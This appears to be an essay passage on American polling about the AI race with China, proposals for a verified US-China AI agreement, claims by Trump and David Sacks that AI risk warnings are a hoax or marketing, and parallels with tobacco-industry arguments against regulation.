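Most Americans think US leadership in AI is important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated its importance at six or more out of ten. Support seems weaker when people can choose a milder answer. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 chose extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over.

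The clearest sign that this feeling can lower support for limits comes from a poll by America's New Majority Project (2024), a Republican-aligned group. The group asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then told them that slowing down could let "China and the Chinese Communist Party" become the world leader, and later asked again. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent.

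The shift is large for such a short message, but the poll probably exaggerates it. Respondents all heard the warning without a rebuttal, and there was no comparison group. People who answer the same question twice within minutes can also guess which way the pollster expects them to move. Even after hearing the warning, more respondents still favored limits than speed.

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in which 1,202 adults assessed arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire without human control. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies an advantage. But 74 to 81 percent found the arguments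 in favor convincing, and 74 percent supported the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties. This shows that people can find an argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion. Weapons are easier to picture than superintelligence, however, so the figures may not apply to proposals to limit superintelligence.

In two polls that made voters choose, most preferred caution on AI to staying ahead of China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed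 them.

The race argument may therefore matter more in Washington than in the rest of the country. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

### A deal that binds both sides

Critics of the race propose an agreement with China that would limit both countries at once. This would remove the reason to continue if the only reason is that China will.

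Even on the right, the idea has support beyond Engagious's focus groups. Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* that 77 percent of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating AI rules with China, although the poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for such rules. The Chinese public might welcome rules too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

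The difficulty with a treaty is trust. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. This is consistent with the support for negotiating, since people can want a treaty with inspectors. Inspectors could look for the thousands of specialized chips and the large amount of electricity that training a frontier model currently requires. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty might then only delay superintelligence, though safety researchers say they need the extra time.

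The US and Chinese governments have so far reached no agreement on AI, though *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that they were considering official talks, according to Transformer. In September Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Trump did not say where Xi had announced this, as Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

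### Is the danger a hoax?

Trump made that claim about Xi in a series of posts on September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump was building on a story already popular among his allies in Silicon Valley. The investor David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". On Fox News, he called Coxon's warning "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to frighten people into accepting a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*.

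Sacks had made a more specific charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would help it. He is right that regulation can help a large developer. A safety rule that costs every developer $10 million a year could put a startup out of business but would hardly affect Anthropic. Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most powerful models could have protected OpenAI in the same way. Rules against releasing models openly would also hurt competitors that give theirs away.

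The companies' record mostly contradicts him. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties fall on Anthropic rather than on startups. OpenAI has opposed or tried to override state rules. Many of the people issuing warnings want a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the leading companies from building the product they value most.

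Trump's argument also works against Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question to arouse suspicion, but if the rules would ruin the companies, the warnings are against their interests, and people who speak against their own interests are usually more believable. The most likely explanation is that executives expect rules they can tolerate.

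Some critics on the left also think the warnings serve the companies, but as advertising. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that describing AGI as a possible tool of global dominance justifies huge investments and helps companies shape policy in their favor. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support.

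Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials fits the marketing theory well, but other evidence does not. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, long before anyone had AI shares to sell. Many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction worked outside the industry, and Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did. The theory explains why a chief executive might exaggerate, but not why people with nothing to sell, or something to lose, agree with him.

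Nor would a selfish motive settle whether the danger is real. An advertising agency planned the "truth" campaign, and cigarettes still caused cancer.

Sacks's version defends the industry as a whole by discrediting Anthropic. The left's version accuses executives of inventing a threat to humanity to raise money, which replaces the charge of recklessness with one of deceit and so doesn't defend the companies.

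### Old arguments and new ones

Tobacco companies have made many of the same arguments. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar et al., 2016) analyzed 65 papers on how the industry resisted taxes and marketing rules. It found one overall story behind dozens of separate arguments, in which a proposed rule leads to a grim future. The industry exaggerates the rule's costs, claims they fall on all of society and denies the rule's benefits. It also presents its own lost profits as everyone's loss. The table compares some of these arguments with their nearest equivalents in the debate over AI.

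| Argument | Tobacco | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will pay | Shops lose jobs and governments lose tax revenue | The country loses innovation and growth |
| The wrong people will gain | Smugglers profit from higher taxes | China profits from American limits |
| The rule will backfire | Plain packs tempt teenagers as "forbidden fruit" | Less careful developers take the lead |
| The rule is unnecessary | Companies follow voluntary codes | Companies can regulate themselves |

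Tobacco and technology companies have also used similar methods. Tobacco companies recruited other people to speak for them, and a 1989 Philip Morris document said the company would sometimes need to speak as independent scientists and sometimes "as the smoker". Meta has funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race with China. Tobacco companies also paid for critiques of unwelcome research. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, attacks a poll by the firm Blue Rose Research that was unfavorable to AI.

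However, ITIF makes a good point about a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested, which claimed that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis. Ulucanlar and colleagues' model can identify familiar arguments, but it can't show that they are wrong. For example, higher cigarette taxes can encourage smuggling, and China could benefit from a rule that bound only Americans. The model also comes from research that treats the tobacco industry as an opponent of public health, and Ulucanlar and colleagues say others still need to test it beyond tobacco.

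An industry can use all of these defenses without disputing that its product is dangerous. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, counted 86 uses of arguments against marketing rules in studies covering 1990 to 2013. The industry warned of unintended consequences in 32 and raised legal objections in 30. It claimed only once that the health effects of smoking were unproven. The counts depend on which cases researchers studied, but they suggest that attacking the rules is more useful to the industry than denying the harm.

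The China argument goes further than any argument the tobacco industry made. Smugglers were a nuisance, but nobody called them a military threat. Oil companies made a more similar argument when they said that other nations would burn the fuel if America did not, a parallel that Talking Points Memo draws. AI companies can also argue that a rival with the same technology would itself be dangerous, as supporters of American arms production could in 1940.

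Some senior people at AI companies share their critics' view that AI is dangerous, which has no real precedent in tobacco or oil. Cigarette makers could unite against outside scientists, but anyone who calls the danger from AI a hoax has to contradict these insiders.
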